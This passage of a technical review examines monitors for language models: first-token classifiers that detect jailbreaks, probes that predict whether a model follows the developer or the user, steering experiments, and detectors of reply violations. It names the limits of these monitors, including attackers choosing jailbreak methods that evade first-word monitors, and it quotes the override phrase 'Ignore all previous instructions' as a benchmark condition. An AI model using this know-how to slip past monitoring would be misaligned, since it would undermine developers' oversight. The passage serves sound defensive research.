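| Classifier on all first-token scores | 81.2% | 42.5% |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 49.7% | 5.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 39.0% | 6.1% |

At the 1% setting, about 47 harmless prompts are falsely flagged. The threshold detects 123 toxic prompts and the classifier detects 294. Neither adds much computation when in use, because the model computes these scores anyway, but the classifier needs labelled prompts (5,082 in this case) and one run of the model on each.

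It is less clear that the classifier measures an inclination to refuse. Hu and colleagues suggest that it partly does, and found that models more resistant to jailbreaks made better detectors. "Cannot" and "Unable" also received some of the highest weights. But "Sorry" ranked far down the list, where weights are usually close to zero, although it ranked near the top when they trained the classifier on a different set of conversations.

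OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 without training it to refuse anything, yet a classifier on its first-token scores caught 40.9% of the toxic prompts with a 1% false alarm rate. That is more than the "Cannot" threshold caught on Llama 2. First-token scores evidently also carry information about a prompt's topic, so refusal may account for only part of the rise from 34% to 81%.

The classifier is also sensitive to its set-up. It caught 81.2% of toxic prompts using log-odds but only 1.1% using raw probabilities. In a separate comparison of models, compressing Llama 2 to lower numerical precision reduced detection from 82.3% to 62.7%. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a classifier trained on ToxicChat caught 31.3% of toxic prompts in the other conversations, while one trained on those conversations caught 66.9%.

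### The first few positions

*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that takes the 50 largest probabilities at each of the first five positions of the answer and converts them to negative logarithms. A support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups, then uses these 250 numbers to label the prompt as attacked or ordinary. The detector does not use the identities of the tokens, so it needs no list of refusal words. It is therefore closer to entropy than to refusal-token mass, and the researchers observed higher first-token entropy on attacked prompts.

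For Llama 2, training used 200 attacks and 400 ordinary prompts, and testing used 1,100 attacks and 2,400 ordinary prompts. For OpenAI's models, only the five largest probabilities at each position were available, so the experiments used 25 positions.

| Model | Attacks caught | Ordinary prompts flagged | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 99.8% | 0% to 0.25% | 0.23 s |
| Vicuna 13B | 93.7% | 11.7% to 12.5% | 0.36 s |
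| GPT-3.5 | 87.2% | 10.0% | – |
| GPT-4 | 85.0% | 9.5% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.2% | 13.3% | – |

The GPT-4 row is based on only 40 attacks. On Vicuna, the method detected 99% of attacks that append an optimized string to the request, but only 79% of attacks in which another language model rewrites the request in fluent language.

Candogan and colleagues count the method as a single pass through the model. Strictly speaking, the model has to generate four tokens before it reaches the fifth position, and the version for OpenAI's models requires 24 tokens first. An operator can still withhold those tokens from the user until the check is complete.

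A more serious limit is the choice of test prompts. Every attack in the test had already succeeded, and the ordinary prompts were everyday instructions and factual questions. The 99.8% therefore measures how well the detector separates successful attacks from everyday requests. Predicting whether an attack will succeed would require separating successful attacks from failed ones, which the test didn't cover.

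### Number tokens in place of refusal words

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, argue that nobody can write a complete list of safety-related words, and use numbers instead. Their method places the user's message in two separate prompts, one to grade how malicious the message is and the other to grade how benign it is, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each prompt includes example messages with grades, called anchors, which define the scale. The method uses nothing from the model's answer to the user.

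The model never has to write a grade. The monitor takes the logits of the number tokens at the first position, turns them into probabilities, drops the least likely numbers and computes the average grade. With $s^{+}$ as the malicious grade and $s^{-}$ as the benign one, the final score is

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}s^{+} + \tfrac{1}{2}(100 - s^{-})$$

and the monitor blocks anything above 50. A message with a malicious grade of 70 and a benign grade of 20 scores 75.

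On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the monitor missed an average of 2.51% of attack prompts across six kinds of jailbreak. It did worst on multilingual jailbreaks, missing 11.75%. It also wrongly blocked 1.91% of harmless prompts from four benchmarks, which included maths and programming tasks. The check used 640 MB of memory and took 0.77 seconds, nearly as long as the 0.86 seconds the unprotected model took to respond. Reading logits that already exist would add much less delay.

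Most of SelfGrader's accuracy comes from the wording of its grading prompts. Removing the anchors let 70.3% of attacks through, and removing the benign prompt raised the false alarm rate to 29.3%. SelfGrader is best understood as a way of prompting the model with a question and measuring its answer precisely, which has little to do with whether the model was about to refuse.

### Weak results as baselines, and misleading first words

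Detectors based on logits have done much worse when other researchers used them as baselines. Zhang and colleagues tested QGuard, which asks a model several handwritten safety questions and reads the scores of "yes" and "no". It blocked every attack, but also nearly every harmless prompt.

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) set a task closer to predicting an outcome in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*. All the prompts were harmful, and the detector had to separate the model's refusals from its compliant responses. Their method groups activation features into functional units and scores each response by how those units behave. One baseline followed the design of single-pass detection, and another used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of harmful prompts.

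| Detector | AdvBench | JBB-Behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroCogMap | 0.984 | 0.953 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.842 |
| Early-token probabilities | 0.486 | 0.570 |

A result near 0.5 is surprising, because the first few tokens of a refusal usually identify it. The cause may be that the baseline sums each token's raw probability over the early positions, whereas Candogan and colleagues used negative logarithms. Raw probabilities also made the classifier perform very badly on ToxicChat. Sun and colleagues list this Llama model as pretrained only, so its refusals may also follow less regular templates than a chat model's.

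NeuroCogMap had another advantage: it read activations from the whole finished answer, which already contained the refusal or the harmful text. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how much the first tokens reveal.

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, paired harmful requests that a model refused with rewritten versions that succeeded. Both answers opened with the same word in 102 of 1,018 pairs (10.0%) on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and in 82 of 1,504 (5.5%) on Gemma-2-2B. A monitor that used only the first word would mislabel one answer in each of these pairs.

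The failures were concentrated in a few jailbreak methods, so an attacker who knew about the monitor could choose one of them and succeed at a rate far above these averages. A fixed list of refusal words could also do worse than one would expect from the counts, because two answers can open with different words that are both missing from the list.

A reasoning model generates its reasoning before its answer, so the monitor can't measure the probability of refusal words at the start of the answer until the reasoning ends. By then, the reasoning may already have determined what the model will do.

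### Which conflicts give a reason to refuse

The results so far concern harmful requests, which safety training teaches models to refuse. When the developer and user disagree over JSON or prose, a model has no reason to refuse, because it can explain the refund policy in either format. The earlier refund example used a probability of 3.5% for "Sorry" to make the arithmetic easy to follow, but a trained chat model would probably give it far less.

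The next table sets out what one would expect from the answers each side calls for. These are inferences, not measurements.

| Conflict | Likely opening if the developer wins | Likely opening if the user wins | Expected refusal-token mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON or prose | A brace | "The" | Near zero |
| English or French | "The" | "Le" | Near zero |
| Fewer than 5 sentences or at least 10 | "The" | "The" | Near zero |
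| Developer bans talk of a competitor's prices | "Sorry" | "Their" | Raised |
| Developer forbids revealing an access code | "Sorry" | "The" | Raised |
| Tutor must not give away answers | "Let's" or "Sorry" | The answer itself | Raised in some models |

The probability of refusal words could help detect conflicts in which obeying the developer means withholding something the user wants. It would probably miss conflicts over the form of an answer that the model is willing to give. Detectors trained on refusal patterns in the activations would probably miss them too.

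Even a ban on a topic may not raise the probability of refusal words at the start of the answer. If the system message tells the assistant to steer questions about competitors towards the shop's own products, an answer that follows this instruction starts with those products and contains no refusal.

Where the mass does rise, its meaning depends on what the monitor is for. Take the ban on competitors' prices, with a usual mass of 0.1%:

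- At 90%, a conflict is probably present and the developer will probably win.
- At 5%, a conflict is probably present but the user will probably win.
- At 0.1%, there may be no conflict, or the model may have overlooked the rule completely.

A detector of conflicts should flag both of the higher values, while a detector of likely violations should flag only the 5%. Neither can catch a model that breaks the rule without any increase in the probability of refusal words, which is when the developer most needs a warning.

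A model may also refuse because the user asked for something harmful, or for a live stock price that it cannot look up. An operator could distinguish these refusals from those caused by the developer's rule by running the prompt with and without the rule. For a phishing request, the total probability of refusal words might be 90% both times, while for a question about a competitor it might rise from 0.1% to 5% when the rule is present. Only the second result points to the rule, and the comparison requires processing the prompt twice.

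### Opening tokens for each side

A monitor could cover disputes about format by replacing the refusal words with two sets of tokens, $D$ for openings that obey the developer and $U$ for openings that obey the user. It would then compare their probabilities:

$$C = \ln \frac{\sum_{t \in D} p(t \mid x)}{\sum_{t \in U} p(t \mid x)}$$

In the original refund example, the brace had a probability of 70.5% and "The" had 26.0%, so $C$ is 1.0 and the developer's side is about 2.7 times as likely. With 99% on the brace and 1% on "The", $C$ is 4.6, and with the probabilities reversed it is −4.6. The entropy is 0.056 nats in both cases, but the sign of $C$ shows which side is more likely.

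To compute it, the monitor needs a record of what the developer and the user each asked for, and a list of the tokens that can begin each kind of answer. A JSON reply might open with a brace, a square bracket, a line break or a code-block marker, and prose can open with thousands of different tokens. If another developer requires prose and the user asks for JSON, the monitor has to swap the two sets of opening tokens.

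A classifier trained on first-token scores would still need the system message, or separate training for each product. A 99% probability on the brace means obedience for one developer and a violation for the other, and the scores alone give little information about which developer the classifier is serving.

For some conflicts, no suitable sets exist because the token that distinguishes the possible answers comes well after the opening. A 3-sentence answer and a 12-sentence answer can start with the same word, as can an answer that uses a forbidden word later on and one that never does.

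The approach is most practical when the developer has one fixed rule about format. A company whose billing program accepts only JSON can list the valid openings and raise an alarm when their total probability is low, without knowing what the user wrote. A JSON parser could check the finished reply more reliably, but the probability is available before the first token is sent.

Prompts that ask the model for a grade would avoid the need for token lists. Zhang and colleagues designed SelfGrader so that operators can base its scale on a different standard, so a prompt could ask how strongly the user's request contradicts the developer's rule. A high grade would indicate a conflict but not which instruction the model will follow, because a model can identify a conflict and still break the developer's rule, as Gemma-4-31B-IT did in Kariyappa and Suh's experiment.

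## Probes that read the outcome before the answer starts

A probe can use the activations from any layer instead of the first-token scores. If those activations already reflect whether the model will answer in JSON or prose, and whether the developer or the user asked for that format, a probe could predict which instruction the model will follow without a list of opening words.

### Training a probe

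Researchers give the model many prompts that contain a conflict and label each answer with the side it followed. For each prompt they also save the activations at the last token, usually part of the marker that opens the model's turn. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B this is a vector $h$ of 4,096 numbers. Logistic regression finds a weight for each number, collected in $w$, and an offset $b$:

$$P(\text{developer wins} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

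If $w \cdot h + b$ is 2, the probe predicts an 88% chance that the model will follow the developer, and if it is −2, a 12% chance. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts the probe's weights until the predicted probabilities fit the observed outcomes, usually with a penalty on large weights.

The difference of class means needs no fitting. It takes the average activation when the developer won, $\mu_D$, and subtracts the average when the user won, $\mu_U$:

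$$\theta = \mu_D - \mu_U$$

The probe predicts a developer win when $\theta \cdot h$ is above the halfway point between the two averages.

A probe with far more weights than examples can fit even random labels. The probe in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) had 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples, so the researchers scored it only on examples left out of training. To measure chance performance, they repeated the procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels.

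### Forty-one conflicts and eight models

Balp-Straffon and colleagues wrote 41 conflicts covering language, formatting, word choice, tone and content. After reading replies, they revised the checking scripts for 19 of these conflicts. They combined each conflict with 50 tasks, such as explaining photosynthesis, under four conditions.

| Condition | System message | User message |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reply in JSON | Task |
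| B | None | Reply in JSON, task |
| C | Reply in JSON | Reply in plain English, task |
| D | No format instruction | Reply in JSON, reply in plain English, task |

Conditions A and B test whether a model can follow each instruction alone, and all eight models did so at least 94% of the time. Condition C puts one instruction in the system message and the conflicting one in the user message, then swaps them. It uses five wordings of the system message and five of the user message, including "Ignore all previous instructions". This gives 102,500 conflict prompts per model, out of 114,800 in total.

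Developer compliance under conflict ranged from 0.10 on Llama-3.1-8B to 0.96. Condition D, the same-channel control, helps explain this spread. It puts both instructions in one user message, so any preference for the first one can't come from the authority of the system message. Subtracting compliance in D from compliance in plain condition C gives the effect of the system position. Using the system position added 45 points on Gemma-4-31B, 20 on gpt-oss-20b (an open-weight OpenAI model) and 19 on Gemma-4-E4B. It made almost no difference on Gemma-4-E2B or on Gemma-3-27B, whose prompt format has no separate system role. It lowered compliance by 15 to 29 points on Qwen2.5-7B and the two Llama models, so a developer using those models would have done better, on average, to put the rule at the start of the user's message.

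The probing experiments concentrate on Llama-3.1-8B, which nearly always follows the user's instruction over the developer's. Always guessing "user" would be about 90% accurate, so the researchers balanced the two outcomes and reported balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on replies that followed the developer and the accuracy on replies that followed the user. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure. They excluded replies that followed neither instruction, although these are violations too.

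### How much the prompt's surface explains

Besides logistic regression and the difference of means, Balp-Straffon and colleagues used a mass-mean probe:

$$\theta_{\text{mm}} = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_D - \mu_U)$$

Here $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary among prompts with the same outcome. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the outcome. The table shows each method's best balanced accuracy.

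| Model | Difference of means | Logistic regression | Mass-mean | Metadata baseline | Where the mass-mean probe did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.80 | Last prompt token, layer 26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.75 | Last generated token, layer 19 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.77 | First generated token, layer 15 |

Shuffling the labels on Llama lowered accuracy from 0.97 to between 0.494 and 0.498, so overfitting doesn't explain the original result. Only the Llama figure measures prediction before the answer starts. The best Qwen probe read the last token of a finished answer, and the best gpt-oss probe read a token the model had already generated.

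The metadata baseline is a stricter test than shuffled labels. It is a logistic regression that uses, instead of the activations, which of the 41 conflicts the prompt contains, which wordings the two messages use, and which way round the instructions are. It reaches 0.80 on Llama because some conflicts usually end the same way. The mass-mean probe beats it by 17 points, but the difference of means adds almost nothing on any of the three models.

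Even the 17 points probably overstate what the activations add, because the baseline is weaker than it needs to be. It has one weight for each conflict and a single weight for the order of the instructions, shared by all 41 conflicts. Suppose a model always prefers prose to JSON and bullets to numbers, whoever asks. Placing the first-named instruction of each pair in the system message then helps the developer in one conflict and hurts in the other:

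| Conflict | First-named instruction in the system message | Second-named instruction in the system message |
|---|---|---|
| JSON or prose | User wins | Developer wins |
| Bullets or numbers | Developer wins | User wins |

No single weight for order can fit all four cases, but a lookup table that lists the usual winner for each combination of conflict and order would fit them perfectly. The baseline also omits the task, even though the activations reflect it and it may affect the outcome.

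*One Skill Takes Over* (2026) used the stronger kind of baseline on a related problem, in which an agent's prompt contains two conflicting skills (files of instructions for particular jobs) and one takes over. On three models, including Llama-3.1-8B, guessing the skill that usually takes over for a given pair and order was right for 96% to 99% of these outputs, so a probe at the last prompt token could add almost nothing.

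Another result from Balp-Straffon and colleagues suggests that much of the probes' accuracy comes from features of the prompt. They also trained probes at the last token of the system message, where the activations cannot depend on the user's message because the model hasn't reached it. On both Qwen and gpt-oss, they describe accuracy as high whenever they trained and tested at the same position. A probe at that point can detect which instruction the developer gave, and in this benchmark, unlike in real traffic, that instruction usually reveals which opposing user instruction will follow.

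Probes scored only 0.47 to 0.53 when trained at the last system token and tested elsewhere, or vice versa. The activations at the two positions evidently do not encode the outcome in the same way.

The probes also perform poorly on unfamiliar conflicts. When the researchers trained a mass-mean probe on one category of conflict and tested it on another, balanced accuracy averaged 0.50 on Qwen (range 0.39 to 0.60) and 0.56 on gpt-oss (range 0.42 to 0.67). Even within a category, it averaged only 0.68 and 0.65, below the pooled probe's peaks of 0.95 and 0.93. Smaller training sets may account for part of that drop. Another likely cause is that the pooled probe gains accuracy by detecting which conflict the prompt contains.

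*One Skill Takes Over* had a similar problem with new pairs of skills. It could not show on any of the three models that the probe beat always guessing the first-listed skill. The test used only 16 held-out pairs, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, a developer who adds a new kind of rule has no good reason to expect a probe trained on other rules to work on the new one.

### Why the three probes point in different directions

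Each probe defines a direction in activation space. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. On Llama, the average absolute similarity was 0.022 between the difference of means and the mass-mean direction, 0.069 between the difference of means and logistic regression, and 0.296 between logistic regression and the mass-mean direction. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.012, so the difference of means and the mass-mean direction are nearly unrelated. The three pairs ranked in the same order on Qwen and gpt-oss.

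The probes peak at different values (0.81, 0.92 and 0.97), although Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe them as equivalent classifiers. A small example shows how methods using the same data can differ in both accuracy and direction.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is +1 when the model will follow the developer and −1 when it will follow the user, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The second is the same noise divided by ten, so on its own it gives no information about which instruction the model will follow.

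- The difference of means uses only the first number, because the second has the same average for both outcomes. Its direction is (1, 0), and it is right 84% of the time.
- The mass-mean probe subtracts ten times the second number from the first, which cancels the noise. Its direction is (1, −10), and it is always right.

The cosine similarity between these directions is 0.10. A real activation has thousands of correlated numbers, which can be combined in many ways to cancel noise. Logistic regression also uses these correlations, but its penalty on large weights leads to a different direction.

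### Reading the winner and changing it

The example also suggests why an accurate probe may be a poor tool for changing the outcome. Steering adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to a layer's activations while the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Adding (1, −10) mostly changes the second number. If the model's later layers use only the first number to choose a side, most of the added vector has no effect on that choice.

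Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama at layer 12 on four conflicts: JSON or plain English, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". Each setting produced 768 replies. Strong steering can make the text unusable. In one setting, 98.3% of replies were repetition loops, but the scripts still counted 27.6% of replies as compliant. The researchers therefore measured compliance only among replies that passed a quality check.

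| Direction added at layer 12 | Developer compliance among sound replies |
|---|---|
| None | 0.132 |
| Mass-mean, the direction that best separates the outcomes | 0.156 |
| Logistic regression for one conflict, strength 5 | 0.11 to 0.26 |
| Average of the four single-conflict directions, strength 5 | 0.395 |
| Average of the four single-conflict directions, strength 7 | 0.530 |

Steering along the direction that best predicted the outcome barely changed the model's behaviour, while steering along the average of four probe directions quadrupled compliance. Averaging may cancel what is specific to each conflict and keep what the conflicts share, though the experiment doesn't establish this. A single logistic regression trained on all the conflicts together gave nearly the same direction as the average, but steering with it worked less well.

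It is unclear whether the average direction represents "follow the developer". It worked for lists and opening words whichever instruction the developer had given. It also worked when the developer wanted plain English and the user wanted JSON, with compliance of 0.85, but not in the reverse case, which is the refund example. Similarly, compliance reached 0.95 when the developer required the present tense but stayed near zero when the developer required the past tense. For these two conflicts, the direction may simply push the model towards plain English and away from the past tense. The 0.95 is also doubtful because the tense script checks mainly for past-tense verbs and accepted at least one steered reply written in the future tense.

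In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes could also flag likely factual hallucinations before the answer began, but steering failed to correct them in all seven models tested. In every model above 410 million parameters, the confidence of the model's output detected hallucinations at least as well as the probes did. Balp-Straffon and colleagues do not compare their probes with entropy or first-token probabilities, so the activations may add little information beyond the token distribution.

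Failed steering isn't a serious objection to using a probe as a monitor, because the probe can predict the outcome from something that accompanies the decision without causing it. However, the transfer results suggest that such a correlate may stop predicting the outcome when the prompts change.

### What a micro-averaged score can hide

In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) had earlier probed the same Llama model on a larger set of 120,000 prompts. The prompts contain conflicting instructions about language, word count, sentence count, keyword use and keyword frequency. One of the four framings puts one instruction in the system message and the other in the user message. The other three put both in the user message and add social cues that contrast, for example, a CEO with an intern or a majority with a minority.

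The probe reads the last prompt token and predicts one of three outcomes: the model follows the primary instruction (the developer's, in the first framing), the secondary one, or neither. AUROC rose steeply through the early layers, levelled off around layer 10 of 32, and exceeded 0.89 in every framing. The probe weights for developer-user conflicts were nearly perpendicular to those for social conflicts, another sign that a probe trained on one kind of conflict may not work on another.

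The 0.89 AUROC is micro-averaged. The probe scores three outcomes for each prompt, one of them correct, and micro-averaging pools the scores from all prompts to calculate a single AUROC. When one outcome is much more common than the others, a probe can get a high AUROC by always scoring that outcome highest, regardless of the prompt.

Suppose the model follows the user in 85 of 100 conflicts, the developer in 10, and neither in 5. A useless probe ignores the prompt and always gives those frequencies as its probabilities.

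| Score | Times given to the correct outcome | Times given to an incorrect outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 85 | 15 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 95 |

Comparing every correct score with every incorrect one gives an AUROC of 0.90. Calculated separately for each outcome, it would be 0.5.

Zeng gives no outcome frequencies, but 10% is a realistic rate of developer wins. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that this model followed the developer in 6.6% to 10.8% of cases on similar prompts. The social framings gave a more even split, so micro-averaging would inflate their scores less. The improvement across the early layers also shows that the probe learned something beyond the outcome frequencies. It may have learned to identify the type of constraint, which could help predict the outcome because Geng and colleagues found that models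 have default preferences, such as for longer answers. Zeng reports neither a metadata baseline nor a shuffled-label test.

A smaller experiment, in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), does include some controls. The researchers trained probes on ordinary web text wrapped in the markers for different roles, so the probes learned how gpt-oss-20b represents "system" and "user" text without seeing a conflict. They then fitted a logistic regression on 160 developer-user conflicts, using the ratio of the system and user scores before generation. It predicted whether the model would follow the user with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens, 0.60 for the average size of the activations and 0.52 for shuffled labels. The experiment didn't control for the type of constraint, and 160 prompts is a small sample. The result is still encouraging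 because a regression with one input has much less capacity to memorize individual conflicts than one with 4,096.

### Instructions that push the first token in opposite directions

Zeng also measured how each instruction affects the first token of the answer. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, which raises or lowers the first token's logit. Adding up these direct contributions over each instruction's tokens gives one total for the developer's instruction, $C_D$, and one for the user's, $C_U$. If $C_D$ is −1 and $C_U$ is +4, the developer's instruction lowers the token's logit and the user's raises it.

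In the paper's table, the totals had opposite signs in 25.61% of developer-user conflicts and 16.42% of conflicts between a majority and a minority. An abstract of *Who is In Charge?* gives 17% for developer-user conflicts without explaining the difference.

Zeng calls opposite signs "conflict detection". As a detector, this signal would miss about three quarters of the developer-user conflicts in the test. Many of these misses are unsurprising, because the first token rarely settles a conflict about length. The false-alarm rate is unknown because every prompt in the test contained a conflict. Two compatible instructions might cause a false alarm by pushing a token in opposite directions, for example if one asks for a friendly greeting and the other for JSON with the greeting inside it.

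When the two opposed each other, the table shows the developer's instruction as stronger 10.92% of the time, compared with 71.74% for the majority's. The caption describes these as percentages of all prompts, which can't be right for the majority because only 16.42% of those prompts had opposite signs. They are presumably percentages of the opposed cases.

Zeng's attempt to steer the model had mixed results. The steering vector was the average activation on majority-minority conflicts minus the average on developer-user conflicts. When the developer wanted the word "like" at least ten times and the user wanted it fewer than two times, strong steering produced 20 uses. With the instructions swapped, it produced 339, far over the developer's limit. The vector apparently strengthened the instruction to repeat the word, whether it came from the developer or the user.

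Zeng and colleagues later had much more success because they chose where to intervene by measuring each instruction's influence on the first token. In each attention head where the user's instruction contributed more than the developer's, their method amplified the developer's contribution and reduced the user's. Compliance on one set of conflicts rose from 6.8% to 83.5% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 4.9% to 92.0% on Llama-3.1-70B, the best result. The method needs to know which words make up each instruction, so a separate method has to find the conflict first.

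### Predicting a winner when there may be no contest

The main limitation of both outcome probes is that researchers trained and tested them only on conflicts. Such a probe has to predict which instruction will win for every prompt, even when there is no conflict, as with a question about opening hours.

Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 requests. In 1,000 of them the user contradicts the developer, and in 40 of those the model follows the user. A probe that is 97% accurate on both outcomes would catch about 39 of the 40 violations and raise about 29 false alarms among the other 960 conflicts. The 99,000 requests without a conflict would add another 990 false alarms if the probe predicted "user" on just 1% of them. Neither paper measures how often a probe predicts "user" when there is no conflict.

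A monitor could first use a separate probe to detect whether the developer and user instructions conflict. Being able to predict which instruction the model will follow doesn't show that such a probe would work.

Most of the evidence on probes that detect conflicts comes from contradictory facts. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) paired each prompt containing contradictory documents with a consistent version. A logistic regression on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B distinguished the two versions with an AUROC above 0.85 for most of six conflict types. Conflicts over dates were among the earliest to become detectable, yet the model answered only 19.5% of the date questions correctly. Yang and colleagues attribute the early signal to explicit markers in the text. Their dataset attaches timestamps to many of the statements about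 dates, so the probe may partly be detecting an artifact of how the researchers built the prompts.

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) trained a presence probe on 852 activations from prompts that did or did not contradict a fact the model had memorized. Without retraining, the probe reached AUROCs of 0.875 and 0.839 in two comparisons on claims that Qwen2.5-7B had extracted from biographies. Some signs of factual conflict therefore transfer between tasks. It is an open question whether the same holds when a developer and a user disagree about format, because neither instruction is false.

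In *CRAFT*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show how to study a conflict's presence and its outcome separately. They used linear probes on medical models that read both images and text to find the layers where a contradiction between image and text becomes readable. They also decoded the model's preferred answer at each layer to see when that preference changes.

A presence probe for instructions needs carefully chosen negative examples. Conditions A and B in the benchmark by Balp-Straffon and colleagues contain no conflict, but they also contain only one instruction, so a probe could separate them from condition C by counting instructions. A better match for the refund conflict would keep the developer's demand for JSON and change the user's request from plain prose to JSON, so that the conflicting and non-conflicting prompts both contain two format instructions. The negative examples would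 also need to include prompts where both sides ask for prose, so that the probe couldn't identify a conflict just from the mention of prose.

Research on planted instructions shows how much such controls matter. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), a classifier given only the step number, task length and two measures of prompt length reached an AUROC of 1.000, beating a probe with 107,520 inputs. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) tested probes on six open-weight models against "clean twins", the same moments in the same tasks with no injection. Probes trained in the usual way scored close to 1.00 on the usual test but flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins.

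Adding clean twins, harmless look-alikes and plainly worded attacks to the training data, and using a simpler training method, reduced that figure to 17% and raised AUROC against the twins from 0.87 to 0.98. In applications absent from training, the improved probe flagged only 6% of the twins. But at its default threshold, it caught 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probe.

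## Checking the finished response from hidden states

A probe at the last prompt token can only predict what the model will do. Once the reply is complete, the model's activations (also called hidden states) reflect what it wrote, so a detector can look for an actual violation of the instructions. Ma and colleagues built ELCD (Energy-driven Latent Conflict Detection) to score each finished reply before the user receives it. Despite its name, ELCD detects these violations rather than conflicts between instructions.

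### From a reply to an energy score

ELCD takes the system message, the user's message and the reply as one sequence, and reads the model's last layer. It keeps only the activations at the reply's $n$ tokens, $h_1$ to $h_n$, and joins the last one to their average:

$$v = \left[\,h_n \,;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t\,\right]$$

Llama-2-7B's hidden states have 4,096 numbers per token, so $v$ has 8,192. The average excludes the prompt's tokens, but the reply's activations still carry information about the prompt because the reply's tokens attend to it.

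A small network with three hidden layers turns $v$ into two outputs, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and a formula combines them into the energy:

$$E = -\ln\left(e^{f_1} + e^{f_2}\right)$$

Outputs of 3 and 1 give an energy of −3.13, and outputs of 0.5 and −1 give −0.70. Higher energy is supposed to mean a violation. Training compares a compliant reply with a violating one and penalizes the network unless the violation scores higher by a margin $m$, which Ma and colleagues set to 1:

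$$\text{loss} = \max(0,\; m + E_{\text{compliant}} - E_{\text{violating}})$$

With energies of −3.13 and −0.70, the gap is 2.43 and the loss is zero. If the violation's energy were −2.50 instead, the gap would be 0.63 and the loss 0.37, so training would push the two energies further apart without changing the language model itself.

The last step is to choose a threshold on separate validation data, by default the one with the highest F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall). The operator can block a reply that scores above the threshold, regenerate it or send it to a person for review.

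Ma and colleagues report that during training, compliant replies had energies between −6 and −3 and violations between about −2 and +2. They treat this gap as evidence that a violation is a shift inside the model. But the network that computes the energies is trained to produce such a gap, and for Llama-2-7B it has about 2.1 million weights to fit roughly 2,240 training examples. It could probably produce a gap on those examples even if their labels were random, so only the results on other data count as evidence.

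### Results on familiar and unseen conflicts

The training data cover eight types of rule: letter case, digits, JSON, language, lists, quotation marks, number of sentences and number of words. Each pair of rules appears in both directions, so a reply in prose violates one developer's instructions but follows another's. This is a good design because a violation can't be detected from the reply's format alone.

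Ma and colleagues took their unseen conflicts from three tasks in IHEval, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. The developer asks the model to identify the language of a text, translate the text or list its verbs, and the user's message contains a competing request. In the translation task, for example, the text is a maths problem and the competing request is to solve it.

The table gives each detector's FPR95, with compliant replies as the harmless cases. "Best alternative" is the lowest figure among five other detectors.

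| Model | ELCD, familiar | Best alternative, familiar | ELCD, unseen | Best alternative, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.67% | 90.54% | 16.59% | 74.12% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.27% | 56.14% | 10.27% | 30.31% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.45% | 92.39% | 12.89% | 90.85% |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.70% | 87.20% | 18.10% | 73.79% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 35.11% | 90.04% | 45.00% | 71.00% |

ELCD outperformed every alternative on every model, and it kept its lead when the task changed. But an operator using it on unseen conflicts would withhold between a tenth and nearly half of compliant replies.

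Both halves of $v$ seem to help. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, FPR95 was 6.45% with both, 27.21% with the average alone and 34.36% with the last token alone. The results also depend heavily on the margin. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 increased FPR95 on the same model to 21.13%, a surprisingly large effect given that a network can meet a larger margin mostly by scaling up its outputs. This may mean that training is unstable, and the paper reports only one random seed. The row for a margin of 1.0 matches the main test results exactly, so if Ma and colleagues chose the margin from that comparison, their headline figures are somewhat optimistic.

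### What the other detectors measure

The alternatives were weak partly because they were designed for other tasks. Two of them, from Protect AI and Meta, classify only the prompt, so even a perfect version couldn't detect whether the model went on to obey. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes a detector of English prompt injections. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* explains that the Prompt Guard 2 models label a prompt malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. A customer who asks for the refund policy in plain prose is neither injecting a prompt nor explicitly trying to override earlier instructions.

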